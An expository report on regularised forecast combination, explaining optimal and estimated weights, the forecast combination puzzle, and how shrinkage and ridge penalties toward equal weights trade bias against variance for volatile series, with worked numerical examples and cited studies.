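# Regularised forecast combination for volatile series

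## Combining forecasts and the problem of estimated weights

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one, usually as a weighted average. The forecasts may come from statistical models or survey respondents, and the quantity may be next year's economic growth, tomorrow's electricity demand or the return on a share. A forecaster can weight every source equally or estimate the weights from each source's past performance. Regularised combination is a compromise between the two. The forecaster still estimates the weights, but the fitting criterion includes a penalty for departing from a preferred pattern, most often equal weights.

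*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces forecast averaging to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the truth. The modern literature dates from a 1969 paper by John Bates and Clive Granger, reprinted in *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010). They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and showed that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set.

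### How averaging cancels errors

Suppose inflation turns out to be 3% and two forecasters had predicted 2% and 5%. One was a point too low and the other two points too high. Their average, 3.5%, misses by only half a point. Had the predictions been 4% and 5%, the average would have missed by 1.5 points, which beats the worse forecaster and loses to the better one. Both cases follow from an identity that holds for any pair:

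squared error of the average = mean of the two squared errors − (gap between the forecasts)² / 4

With predictions of 2 and 5, this gives 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25, and with 4 and 5 it gives 2.5 − 0.25 = 2.25. The squared error of the average is therefore never larger than the expected squared error of picking one of the two forecasters at random, and the gain comes entirely from their disagreement. Wang and colleagues caution that errors on opposite sides of the truth are rare in practice, because forecasters use overlapping information and similar methods.

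Over many periods, the gain from averaging forecasts depends on how closely their errors move together. If two unbiased forecasts have the same error variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, the average has error variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated, but cuts it by only a tenth when the correlation is 0.8. Real forecasters' errors tend to be closer to the second case. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, examined predictions of real GDP from 1968 to 2019 in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll. They took every pair of forecasters with at least 40 quarters in common and removed an estimate of the shock that affected all forecasters. Every pair still had positively correlated errors, and most of the correlations were high.

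### The optimal weights

A plain average ignores the fact that some forecasters are better than others. To use that information, put the K forecasts for period t into a vector fₜ, their errors into a vector eₜ, and the combination weights into a vector w whose entries sum to one. The sum-to-one rule has a purpose: as Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, point out, it guarantees an unbiased combination whenever the individual forecasts are unbiased. The combined forecast then has error w′eₜ, with variance w′Σw, where Σ is the error covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances of the individual errors. The weights that make this variance as small as possible are

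w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1)

where 1 stands for a column of K ones. These are the optimal weights. Bates and Granger derived them for pairs of forecasts, and Newbold and Granger extended them to larger sets in 1974. At the optimum every forecast's error has the same covariance with the combined error. If one forecast had a lower covariance than the rest, shifting a little weight toward it would reduce the variance further. The minimum itself is 1/(1′Σ⁻¹1). It can't exceed the error variance of the best single forecast, since putting all the weight on that forecast was one of the options.

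For two forecasts with error standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the weight on forecast 1 is

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

With uncorrelated errors this reduces to σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²). Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, use that case to show that the simple average, the combination that gives each forecast the weight 1/K, is then optimal only if the two variances are equal. Now take a good forecast with error variance 1 and a poor one with error variance 4, and let the correlation vary:

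| Correlation of errors | Optimal weights (good, poor) | Variance, optimal weights | Variance, simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.33, −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

In this example, the simple average is worse than the good forecast alone in every row. The negative weight in the last row is correct because, when the errors are highly correlated, the poor forecast carries information about the error in the good one, and subtracting a third of the poor forecast removes some of that error. The best weights also change substantially with ρ, which nobody observes.

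The formula assumes unbiased forecasts, constant error variances, a loss that grows with the square of the error and, most importantly, a known Σ. That matrix has K(K + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 3 for two forecasters and 276 for 23. In practice, the person combining the forecasts estimates these entries by averaging past squared errors and cross-products over T periods, then uses them in the same formula to get estimated weights.

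### The same weights from a regression

In 1984 Granger and Ramu Ramanathan, in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, recast the problem as ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data. Regress the past outcomes yₜ on the past forecasts, with no constant term and with coefficients that must sum to one. The coefficients are the estimated weights. The reason takes one line of algebra. When the weights sum to one,

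yₜ − w′fₜ = w′(yₜ1 − fₜ) = w′eₜ

so the sum of squared residuals is T times w′Σw, with the sample version of Σ in place of the true one. Minimising one minimises the other. With two forecasts the job is smaller still: regress yₜ − f₂ₜ on f₁ₜ − f₂ₜ, and the slope is the weight on forecast 1.

Granger and Ramanathan did not recommend this version. They compared it with a regression that left the weights free and another that also added a constant, which can absorb bias in the forecasts. The regression with free weights and a constant gave the best forecasts of quarterly hog prices, both in and out of sample. But *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) lists several papers that contested their advice on theoretical, empirical and simulation grounds, and results for one commodity are weak evidence for a general rule. Zou and colleagues describe another drawback of free weights. If the weights don't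 sum to one, the combined error contains a fraction of the outcome, so when the series drifts slowly, the errors do too.

The regression form of the 1984 paper lasted. It brought regression methods to forecast combination, along with their familiar problems. The forecaster must estimate K coefficients, or K − 1 with the sum-to-one rule, from T observations on regressors that closely resemble one another. Once K is well above T, the least-squares problem has no unique solution. Diebold and Shin faced this problem in their study of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, with 23 forecasters and a window of 20 quarters.

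### The forecast combination puzzle

In theory, optimal weights can't do worse than the simple average, because equal weights are one of the possible choices, but estimated weights often do. Elliott and Liao note that this pattern was already visible in Bates and Granger's paper. In Newbold and Granger's 1974 comparison of methods, weights that used estimated correlations did poorly, and treating the errors as uncorrelated worked better. The M-competition, a forecasting contest of the early 1980s that covered 1,001 series, included two combinations. Both did well against the individual methods, and the simple average was the better of the two.

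Clemen reviewed more than 200 works and found that the simple average performed best or nearly best in many studies. He asked the field why it works so well and under what conditions other methods do better. The rest of this report in effect addresses the second question.

*Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, by Stock and Watson (2004), used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they did worse than a benchmark based only on past output growth. Combinations often beat that benchmark. The most successful combinations, including the mean, reacted least to the recent performance of individual forecasts. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits Stock and Watson with coining the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated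 finding that simple combinations beat sophisticated adaptive ones in practice.

Recent evidence favours the simple average less strongly than the name "forecast combination puzzle" suggests. Elliott and Liao formed all 6,648 groups of three US forecasters who had predicted GDP growth in more than 40 of the same quarters, and compared the simple average with estimated weights in each group. The estimated weights were always more accurate in the sample used to fit them, as least squares ensures. Out of sample, the simple average was more accurate in about half the groups. Because the groups share members, these are far fewer than 6,648 separate tests. The setting also favours estimation, since each group has only two free weights to estimate from more than 40 quarters. The simple average still did about as well without estimating any weights, which is the puzzle in its mildest form. The usual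 explanation is that error in the estimated weights reduces accuracy more than the better weighting improves it. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) supports this with simulations.

### Adding a penalty

If equal weights waste information and estimated weights are too noisy, a natural response is to settle somewhere in between. The general penalised problem is to choose w so as to minimise

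sum over t of (yₜ − w′fₜ)² + λ · P(w)

The sum is the past squared error, as in the regression. P(w) is the penalty, which grows as the weights move away from a preferred pattern, and λ is the penalty strength. To pull the weights toward equality, P(w) could be the sum of their squared distances from 1/K. Diebold and Shin describe this as coaxing the weights toward the simple average without forcing them there.

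Setting λ to zero removes the penalty and returns the estimated weights. When λ is very large, the past data have almost no effect, and the weights are determined by the target towards which the penalty shrinks them. If the target is equal weights, the result is the simple average. If the target is zero and the weights are not required to sum to one, all the weights shrink to zero and so does the combined forecast, which is rarely desirable.

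In between, the weights move from one extreme toward the other. When they travel in a straight line, it's easy to describe the position by the share s of the distance from estimated to equal weights:

w(s) = (1 − s) · (estimated weights) + s · (1/K)

An estimated weight of 0.9 in a pair of forecasts becomes 0.8 at s = 0.25 and 0.5 at s = 1. The share s is easier to interpret than λ, whose size depends on the units of the series and the length of the sample, so a λ of 10 may mean severe shrinkage in one application and negligible shrinkage in another. Diebold and Shin tried 200 values of λ, from almost zero to more than three million.

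### Three meanings of "volatile"

Writers on forecasting call a series volatile for at least three different reasons, and a penalty does not do the same work in each.

The series may have a large unpredictable part that every forecaster misses. Elliott and Liao model the outcome as a predictable mean plus a shock, and each forecast as that same mean plus the forecaster's own noise. The shock adds the same amount to the error variance of every combination whose weights sum to one, so it leaves the optimal weights unchanged but reduces their proportional advantage over other weights. Suppose the forecasters' own noise is uncorrelated, with the error variances given for the good and poor forecasts in the earlier table. Without a common shock, the simple average has an error variance of 1.25, which is 56% above the optimum of 0.80. A common shock with variance 10 raises these figures to 11.25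 and 10.80, a gap of about 4%. The shock also makes the optimal weights harder to estimate from past data.

A series may alternate between calm and turbulent periods, with occasional errors far larger than a normal distribution would produce. Financial returns are the standard example of this pattern, called clustered variance with heavy tails. If turbulence multiplies all the error variances and covariances by the same factor, that factor cancels out of the formula and the optimal weights don't change. The estimated weights still become less reliable, because least squares gives large errors a disproportionate influence. Suppose the error variance is 1 in 36 periods and 25 in another 4. Those 4 periods supply about three quarters of the expected sum of squares, so the estimated weights mostly reflect which forecaster happened to do well in them. Researchers recognised this problem early.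 Clemen cites a 1984 study by Engle, Granger and Kraft that combined inflation forecasts using an ARCH model, in which the variance depends on the size of recent shocks.

Weights are hardest to estimate when the relationships in a series change. If a predictor stops working, a central bank alters its policy, or one forecaster improves, Σ and the optimal weights change too. Elliott and Liao note that a regression over the whole past estimates the average of the optimal weights rather than the ones that apply today. Using only recent data helps, but it leaves fewer observations, and Wang and colleagues warn that a short estimation window makes the weights noisy. Stock and Watson's data show this kind of instability, and they remark that their results are hard to explain with theory that assumes stationarity, meaning that statistical properties stay fixed.

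One series can of course be volatile in all three ways at once. Stock returns come close.

### How researchers score the trials

Estimated weights look good on the data used to fit them, so only out-of-sample error, the error on periods not used in the fitting, is evidence of how well they work. Researchers usually measure it with a rolling window. They estimate the weights on the most recent stretch of, say, 20 quarters, combine the forecasts for the next target date, record the error, move the window forward one quarter and repeat. An expanding window also keeps the old observations. For a forecast several periods ahead, the window has to stop early because the latest outcomes are not yet available when the forecaster sets the weights.

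In a trial, Diebold and Shin predicted euro-area GDP growth for the 65 quarters from 2000Q4 to 2016Q4, using windows of up to 20 quarters. They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which is in the same units as the series. The simple average of all 23 forecasters had an RMSE of 1.50 percentage points. The median forecaster had 1.53 and the best had 1.40, though nobody could have known in 2000 who the best would be. A penalised method that kept about three forecasters at a time and averaged their forecasts also reached 1.40.

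RMSE depends on how hard the series is to predict, so studies are easier to compare using the ratio of a method's RMSE to that of the simple average. Here the ratio is 1.40/1.50, or 0.93, a reduction of 7%. The same result is a 13% reduction in mean squared error, so it matters which measure a study reports. The gain is also overstated, because Diebold and Shin chose λ with hindsight, as the value that gave the lowest error over the evaluation period.

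A gap of that size could still be luck. The standard check is the test in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1994), which uses the difference between the two methods' squared errors in each period. If the methods are equally accurate, these differences should average about zero. The test statistic is their mean divided by its standard error, and in large samples it roughly follows a standard normal distribution when accuracy is equal. The standard error must allow for correlation between neighbouring periods, because year-ahead forecasts issued every quarter overlap and are affected by the same surprises. The test requires only the two records of errors and makes no assumption about which model is correct.

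The test statistic for the reduction from 1.50 to 1.40 was 1.06, with a one-sided p-value of 0.15. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least that large in favour of the penalised one would occur about 15% of the time, so the improvement is not significant at the usual 5% level. The methods may still differ in accuracy, because 65 overlapping forecasts give the test little power to detect a gain of 7%.

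## Why shrinking the weights can lower forecast error

A 7% gain over 65 overlapping forecasts is weak evidence for shrinkage, but there are also theoretical reasons to expect a gain. Estimated weights add to the expected squared error because they are noisy, and equal weights add to it because they ignore useful information. When the two sets of weights are mixed, each of these errors scales with the square of that set's share, so an equal mix keeps only a quarter of each. The total is then lower than with either set alone, unless one error is at least three times the other.

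### What it costs to estimate the weights

Suppose that the K forecasts are unbiased, that their errors follow a joint normal distribution with a fixed Σ, and that errors from different periods are independent. Let V be the error variance under the optimal weights. The forecaster estimates the weights from T past periods, using the sum-to-one regression without a constant, and applies them to a new period. The expected squared error is

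V · (T − 1) / (T − K)

By a standard result on least squares with normally distributed regressors, estimating p coefficients from T observations adds V · p/(T − p − 1) to the expected squared error of a new prediction. Requiring the K weights to sum to one leaves K − 1 free coefficients, so the added error, v, is V(K − 1)/(T − K). With two forecasts and 40 periods, v is less than 3% of V. With ten forecasts it is 30%, and cutting the window to 20 periods raises it to 90%.

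As a proportion of V, the error variance added by estimating the weights depends only on K and T, even though the weights are much noisier for some sets of forecasts than for others. Blanc (2016), in *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models*, derives the variance of the estimated weights. Suppose two forecasts have error standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.8. The optimal weight on the better one is 0.73. Estimated from 40 periods, that weight has a standard error of about 0.24, so estimates from 0.26 to 1.2 would be unremarkable. The added error variance is still small, and Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) make the reason explicit in *The forecast combination puzzle*. If the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts, the added error variance is the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the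 two forecasts. Highly correlated forecasts produce unstable weights, but they are also so alike that moving weight between them changes little.

Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, uses the simpler approximation (K − 1)/T for the proportional loss in accuracy from estimating the weights, and checks it by simulation. With four forecasts, 40 periods and a Σ for which equal weights are optimal, estimated weights did about 7.5% worse than the simple average, which matches 3/40. The exact formula gives 8.3%. In two other designs, the simple average was 12.5% worse than the true optimum but only 5% worse than the estimated weights, because estimation error had removed more than half of the available gain.

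### The best mixture

Write the estimated weights as the optimal weights plus a deviation d, and the equal weights as the optimal weights plus a deviation g. The entries of d sum to zero, and so do those of g. Sampling noise produces d, which averages zero over repeated samples, while g is fixed. Moving a share s of the way toward equality gives

w(s) = (optimal weights) + (1 − s)d + s·g

The error variance of this combination contains squared terms and cross-products. At the optimum every forecast's error has the same covariance with the combined error, so the cross-products between the optimal weights and either deviation are zero. The cross-product of d and g averages to zero because d does. What remains is

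expected squared error = V + (1 − s)²v + s²b

where b is the excess of the simple average's error variance over V. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s = v / (v + b)

and the expected squared error there is V + vb/(v + b). The excess over V is smaller than v and smaller than b, so the best mixture beats both estimated and equal weights whenever neither cost is zero.

This is a bias–variance trade-off. The variance part, (1 − s)²v, comes from weights that would have been different in another sample. The bias part, s²b, comes from weights that are wrong on average. Bias in the weights does not bias the combined forecast, because the weights still sum to one.

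Suppose there are ten forecasts and 40 past periods of a calm series, with V = 0.50 and an error variance of 0.75 for the simple average. Estimated weights give an expected squared error of 0.50 × 39/30 = 0.65, so v = 0.15 and b = 0.25. The best share is 0.15/0.40 = 0.375, which lowers the expected squared error to about 0.59, 9% less than with the estimated weights and 21% less than with the simple average.

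Nobody knows v and b exactly, so it matters how far a forecaster can miss the best s. Rearranging the inequality (1 − s)²v + s²b < b shows that the mixture beats the simple average for every s between

(v − b)/(v + b) and 1

In the calm example the lower limit is negative, so any mixture works, including the estimated weights. The best s is midway between the two limits, and missing it by some amount adds (v + b) times the square of that amount to the loss. In this example, an error of 0.2 in s adds 0.016, which is less than 3% of the minimum loss.

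For someone whose fallback is the simple average, shrinking too little is riskier than shrinking too much. Too much shrinkage gives up part of the gain but still does better than equal weights, while too little can do worse than equal weights if v is larger than b. The usual way to choose s is cross-validation, which tries out candidate values on past periods held back from the fitting. Wachslander (2025), in *Analyzing and Correcting Biased Machine Learning-Based Tuning of Weight Shrinkage*, found that cross-validation shrank too much in most of the simulated settings, so its typical mistake is the safer one.

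All of this concerns expected error while conditions stay stable. If Σ changes after the estimation window, the limits no longer hold.

### Adding variance that nobody can predict

Adding a shock that every forecaster misses makes the series volatile in the first of the three senses. A shock with variance 1 raises V from 0.50 to 1.50 and the simple average's error from 0.75 to 1.75. The difference b stays at 0.25, but v triples to 0.45 because it is proportional to V.

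The table adds a third case, with a shock variance of 4. Its last column shows how many past periods the forecaster would need for estimated weights to perform as well as the simple average.

| Variance of common shock | Estimated weights | Simple average | Best s | Error at best s | Gain over simple average | Periods to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.59 | 21% | 28 |
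| 1 | 1.95 | 1.75 | 0.64 | 1.66 | 5% | 64 |
| 4 | 5.85 | 4.75 | 0.84 | 4.71 | 0.8% | 172 |

Volatility of this kind therefore calls for stronger shrinkage and leaves less to gain over the simple average. The absolute gain, b²/(v + b), falls as v rises, and the proportional gain falls faster because the total error is growing. The range of s that beats the simple average also narrows, from values above 0.29 when the shock variance is 1 to values above 0.69 when it is 4.

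The gain over estimated weights moves the other way, rising from 9% in the calm series to 15% and then 19%. A trial on a noisy series can therefore show a large improvement from shrinkage even when simple averaging would have achieved nearly all of it, so shrinkage should be compared with the simple average.

### When equal weights are exactly optimal

If b is zero, the best s is 1 and estimated weights are not worth using, however much data there is. Elliott shows that b is zero if and only if every row of Σ has the same sum. Under equal weights, the covariance of forecast i's error with the combined error is the sum of row i divided by K. Equal row sums therefore make these covariances equal, which is the condition for an optimum. They also mean that the all-ones vector is an eigenvector of Σ.

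Forecasts with equal variances and equal correlations meet the condition, but so do many less tidy sets. Consider three forecasts with this error covariance matrix:

| | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Forecast 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Forecast 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Forecast 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Every row sums to 2. Forecast 3 has an error variance 40% higher than forecast 1, but its optimal weight is the same because its errors covary less with those of the other forecasts. Ranking forecasters by past accuracy would not show this. With only two forecasts, both have the same covariance term, so equal weights are optimal only when the variances are equal. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the row-sum condition the "Golden Criterion" and applies it to forecasts of US share returns.

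Real covariance matrices won't meet the condition exactly, but b is small when the row sums are nearly equal. Elliott also bounds b for forecasts like those in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, where error variances are similar and correlations are almost never negative. If the variances are equal and no correlation or optimal weight is negative, the simple average is at most 11% worse than the optimum with three forecasts and at most 25% worse with four. Reaching the 11% maximum requires two forecasts with uncorrelated errors. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.4, which is low for the survey, and the third forecast still has an optimal weight of zero, the simple average is less than 5% worse.

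For three forecasts, the error added by estimating the weights, v, is 2/(T − 3) of V. Under Elliott's restrictions, estimated weights therefore can't beat the simple average with fewer than 21 periods, even in the most favourable case. With the correlation of 0.4, they need more than 45 periods.

The survey results fit this. Elliott (2011) formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters of real GDP, each with at least 15 quarters in common, and fitted the weights on the first two thirds of each record. Out of sample, the simple average was more accurate in 64% of the groups. In the later study by Elliott and Liao, which required more than 40 common quarters, it was more accurate only about half the time. The shortest records in the 2011 study left ten quarters for fitting. The formula implies that estimating the weights adds error equal to 29% of V with ten quarters, compared with about 5% with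 40. The change between the studies is in the direction the formula implies, although they also differ in other ways.

Combining more forecasts does not necessarily increase the potential gain from using optimal weights instead of a simple average. Elliott proves that if each error is a common shock plus individual noise, and the noise has no common component, the error variances of both combinations approach the variance of the shock as K grows. Then b goes to zero while the number of weights to estimate rises.

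### Estimation error as the explanation of the puzzle

In the notation used here, Smith and Wallis explain the forecast combination puzzle by v being greater than b. They also reappraised a 2003 study by Stock and Watson of forecasts made around the 2001 US recession. The simple average did better in that study, but they judged its advantage too small to matter in practice. When v and b are both small, the simple average and the estimated weights perform almost equally well, so a better result for one is little evidence that it is the better method.

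They also support the old advice to ignore the covariances between forecast errors and weight each forecast by the inverse of its error variance. This method also accepts bias to reduce variance, but it fixes the correlation at zero instead of shrinking the weights toward equality. The bias can be large. For the good and poor forecasts of the earlier example, at a correlation of 0.8, these weights give an error variance of 1.31, compared with 0.80 for the optimal weights and 2.05 for the simple average.

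Claeskens and colleagues followed the design of one of Smith and Wallis's simulations. They generated series in which each value depends on the previous two and combined two forecasts, one based on the latest value and the other on the value before it. The forecasts used the true parameters, so only the weights had to be estimated. Each setting had 30 observations and a million repetitions. Three of the settings show the range of outcomes, in error variances:

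| Coefficients on the last two values | Simple average | Estimated weights | Estimated, ignoring covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| 0.5, −0.7 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.44 |
| 0.5, −0.9 | 2.71 | 2.28 | 2.32 |

In the first row the two forecasts have equal error variances, so equal weights are optimal and the whole difference comes from estimating the weights. Across all the settings with equal coefficients, that difference was between 3.5% and 4%. The formula gives a close figure, 3.8% for weights estimated from 28 past errors, even though some of these errors are correlated over time.

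In the second row, estimated and equal weights tie, so v and b are about the same. The best s is then one half, which removes half of the excess error and would bring the error variance down to about 1.44, the same as when the covariances were ignored. In the third row, the forecasts differ so much in accuracy that estimated weights clearly do better than equal ones. The best s is only about 0.13, and shrinking that far would improve on the estimated weights by less than 1%.

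Claeskens and colleagues note in their theoretical analysis that most derivations treat the weights as fixed and account for estimation afterwards. In practice, the forecaster often computes the weights and the forecasts from the same data, so the two may be correlated. The combination can then be biased even if every individual forecast is unbiased. The bias equals the covariance between the weight on forecast 1 and the difference between the forecasts. The formula V(T − 1)/(T − K) leaves out this bias because its derivation treats the weights and forecasts as independent. In the simulations, the squared bias was negligible.

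### A rule for the amount of shrinkage

Blanc derives a rule for choosing s from this trade-off. The general version allows Σ to differ between the estimation window and the forecast period. If Σ stays the same, the rule simplifies to v/(v + b), with a slightly larger v because Blanc also subtracts each forecast's average past error, which changes the divisor from T − K to T − K − 1. In the calm example, this raises the best s from 0.375 to 0.383.

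For two forecasts the same algebra tells a forecaster when it is worth estimating weights at all. Without any shrinkage, estimated weights beat the simple average once

T > 3 + (1 − ρ²) · (2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₂² − σ₁²))²

If the error standard deviations differ by 10% and the errors are uncorrelated, estimated weights need 113 periods to outperform the simple average. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the requirement to 43. If one standard deviation is twice the other, five periods are enough. Blanc tested the formula by repeating a 1990 simulation study by Schmittlein and colleagues, with 10,000 runs per setting instead of 100. For samples of 10, 25, 50 and 100 periods, the formula correctly separated the settings in which the simple average was more accurate from those in which the estimated weights were.

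To see how much shrinkage realistic forecasts might need, Blanc took the errors of 23 methods on 1,428 monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition, whose results appeared in 2000. For most methods, the average correlation between their errors and those of the other methods was around 0.8 or higher. Blanc computed a covariance matrix for each series, treated it as the true one and calculated the best shrinkage level s for groups of two to ten forecasts. When there were barely more periods than forecasts, the median best s was above 0.75. The median fell steeply as the sample grew and changed little after about 25 periods. For pairs of forecasts, the best s varied from almost zero to almost one across series, even with 100 periods.

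Larger groups needed less shrinkage, provided the sample was not too small, and each added forecast lowered the expected error. Blanc notes that this conflicts with the usual advice to combine only a few forecasts, and suggests the conflict arises because the analysis leaves out changes in Σ. The small samples are probably another reason, since each covariance matrix was estimated from only 18 errors per method. With ten forecasts and normally distributed errors, the minimum variance computed from 18 periods is on average about half the true V. Such a matrix exaggerates the gain from optimal weights. It makes v too small and b too large, and so understates the shrinkage needed, most of all in the largest groups.

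Anyone who applies the rule to a single series faces the same difficulty. The residuals of the weighting regression give a reasonable estimate of V, and v follows from it. But b depends on the unknown optimal weights, and substituting the estimated weights makes sampling noise look like real differences between the forecasts.

### Heavy tails and clustered variance

The formula for v also relies on normal errors with a constant variance. Elliott describes the loss under those assumptions as a lower bound and notes that fatter tails or a changing Σ would raise it.

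Suppose turbulence multiplies all the errors in period t by a common factor cₜ. In large samples, the estimated weights are then about as precise as if they came from

(sum of cₜ²)² / (sum of cₜ⁴)

calm periods. Take the earlier case of 36 periods with error variance 1 and 4 periods with variance 25. The effective number is 136²/2,536, or about 7, instead of 40. For two forecasts, the estimation cost rises from under 3% of V to about 14%. If the simple average is 5% worse than the optimum, the standard formula recommends an s of about a third, when the best value is closer to three quarters.

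Heavy tails have a similar effect even without clustering. The multivariate t distribution is a common model for errors that are occasionally extreme, and its tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom fall. In large samples, estimating the weights adds twice as much error with six degrees of freedom as it does under a normal distribution, and three times as much with five. Doubling v in the calm example raises the error of the estimated weights from 0.65 to 0.80, worse than the simple average, and raises the best s from 0.375 to 0.55.

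If the forecaster knew the factors cₜ, dividing each period's errors by its factor before estimating the weights would restore the full 40 periods. In practice, the factors have to be estimated from the same short record. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* (Blanc and Setzer, 2020) reports this problem in a test of the shrinkage rule on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, where the usual assumptions about the error distribution probably do not hold. The rule improved on both estimated and equal weights when the assumptions were met, for example after the past data had been standardised. Preparing the data is therefore part of the method, and the formula is likely to recommend too little shrinkage when applied to raw errors from a turbulent series.

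## Penalties that pull weights toward a chosen target

The shrinkage rule moves every weight the same fraction of the way toward 1/K. A penalty inside the regression moves some weights further than others, depending on how much information the past data contain about each, and its target can be something other than equal weights.

### Ridge toward zero

The standard ridge penalty is the sum of squared weights. The forecaster minimises

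sum over t of (yₜ − w′fₜ)² + λ · (sum over i of wᵢ²)

and does not require the weights to sum to one. Put the past forecasts in a matrix F, with a row for each period and a column for each forecast, and the past outcomes in a vector y. The solution is

w = (F′F + λI)⁻¹F′y

where I is the identity matrix. Adding λ to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible, so ridge gives a unique answer even with more forecasts than periods.

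In most regressions zero is a natural target, because a coefficient of zero means that a variable has no effect, but in forecast combination every regressor is already an estimate of the outcome. If ten economists all expect inflation of about 2%, giving each of them a weight of zero produces a forecast of 0%. Adding an unpenalised constant would change the forecast to the average past outcome, which still ignores what the economists expect.

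A mild ridge penalty toward zero can still be useful when the series sits well away from zero, because it equalises the weights before it greatly shrinks the forecast. Suppose two forecasts have a sum close to 4 in each of 20 quarters, squared differences that add up to 10, equal sums of squares, and unpenalised weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Ridge multiplies the total of the two weights by 160/(160 + λ) and the difference between them by 5/(5 + λ), where 160 is half the sum of (f₁ + f₂)² and 5 is half the sum of (f₁ − f₂)². At λ = 5 the total falls only to 0.97 while the difference halves, which gives weights of about 0.68 and 0.28. At λ = 160 the weights are 0.26 and 0.24, and two forecasts of 2 combine into a forecast of 1.

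This helps explain a result in Diebold and Shin's trial on the European survey. At its best λ, 2.66, ridge toward zero had an RMSE of 1.51 percentage points, almost the same as the simple average's 1.50. If the 23 forecasts averaged about 1.5%, that penalty would lower the total weight by less than 1%. With much larger penalties, the combined forecast approached zero and became less accurate.

Ridge with free weights did far worse in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026), which combined entries to the M5 competition, a 2020 contest to forecast Walmart's sales. With 15 teams and 21 days of past forecasts, ridge had a scaled error of 0.935, against 0.351 for the simple average. With 20 teams, almost as many as days, ridge's error was 2.314. Su and colleagues blame the unconstrained weights and the short history.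 The penalty may also have been too weak. They used the default ridge method of a standard software library, which tries only λ = 0.1, 1 and 10, and those values are tiny beside squared sales in the thousands. The result is therefore better evidence against free weights with almost no penalty than against shrinking weights toward zero.

### Ridge toward equal weights

Egalitarian ridge replaces the squared weights in the penalty with squared distances from 1/K. Diebold and Shin show that ordinary ridge software can fit it. Let δᵢ = wᵢ − 1/K, and let f̄ₜ be the simple average for period t. Then

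yₜ − w′fₜ = (yₜ − f̄ₜ) − δ′fₜ

and the penalty is λ times the sum of the δᵢ². This is an ordinary ridge regression of the simple average's past errors on the individual forecasts, so

w = (1/K)1 + (F′F + λI)⁻¹F′(y − f̄)

The weights differ from 1/K only to the extent that the individual forecasts help predict the simple average's errors. As the penalty λ grows, the second term shrinks to zero, leaving the simple average. In the European survey trial, egalitarian ridge did no better than the simple average.

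This version leaves the total of the weights free. If the weights must sum to one, the sum of their squared distances from 1/K equals the sum of their squares minus 1/K. The two penalties then differ only by a constant, so ridge "toward zero" also pulls the weights toward equality. Under this constraint, ridge has the same effect as adding a constant to every forecast's error variance. Capistrán and Timmermann (2009) instead kept the forecasts equally weighted and estimated the level by regressing the outcome on a constant and the simple average.

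With two forecasts and weights that sum to one, the algebra is short. Let w be the weight on forecast 1, ŵ its unpenalised estimate and D the sum over past periods of (f₁ₜ − f₂ₜ)². Apart from a constant, the criterion is

D(w − ŵ)² + 2λ(w − ½)²

The 2 appears because both weights move away from one half together. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (Dŵ + 2λ · ½) / (D + 2λ)

With D = 10, ŵ = 0.9 and λ = 5, the weight is (9 + 5)/20 = 0.7, halfway between the estimate and equal weighting. The penalty has the same effect as adding data in which the squared disagreements sum to 2λ and the best weight is one half. If the two forecasters had disagreed more, so that D was 90, the same λ would have lowered the weight only to 0.86.

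### Why ridge moves some weights further than others

With two forecasts, the weights can move in only one direction, so egalitarian ridge and a uniform move toward 1/K can produce the same weights. With three, their weights can differ. Suppose forecasts A and B are nearly identical, with squared differences that sum to 2, while the squared differences between C and the average of A and B sum to 22.5. Suppose also that the two sets of differences are uncorrelated over the sample. The table compares egalitarian ridge at λ = 5 with a uniform move that leaves the same weight on C.

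| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated weights | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Uniform move, s = 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Egalitarian ridge, λ = 5 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Ridge shrinks each contrast between forecasts by a fraction λ/(d + λ), where d is the squared disagreement along that contrast, scaled to unit length. With λ = 5, ridge removes five sixths of the gap between the weights on A and B, where d is 1, and a quarter of the gap between C and the other two, where d is 15.

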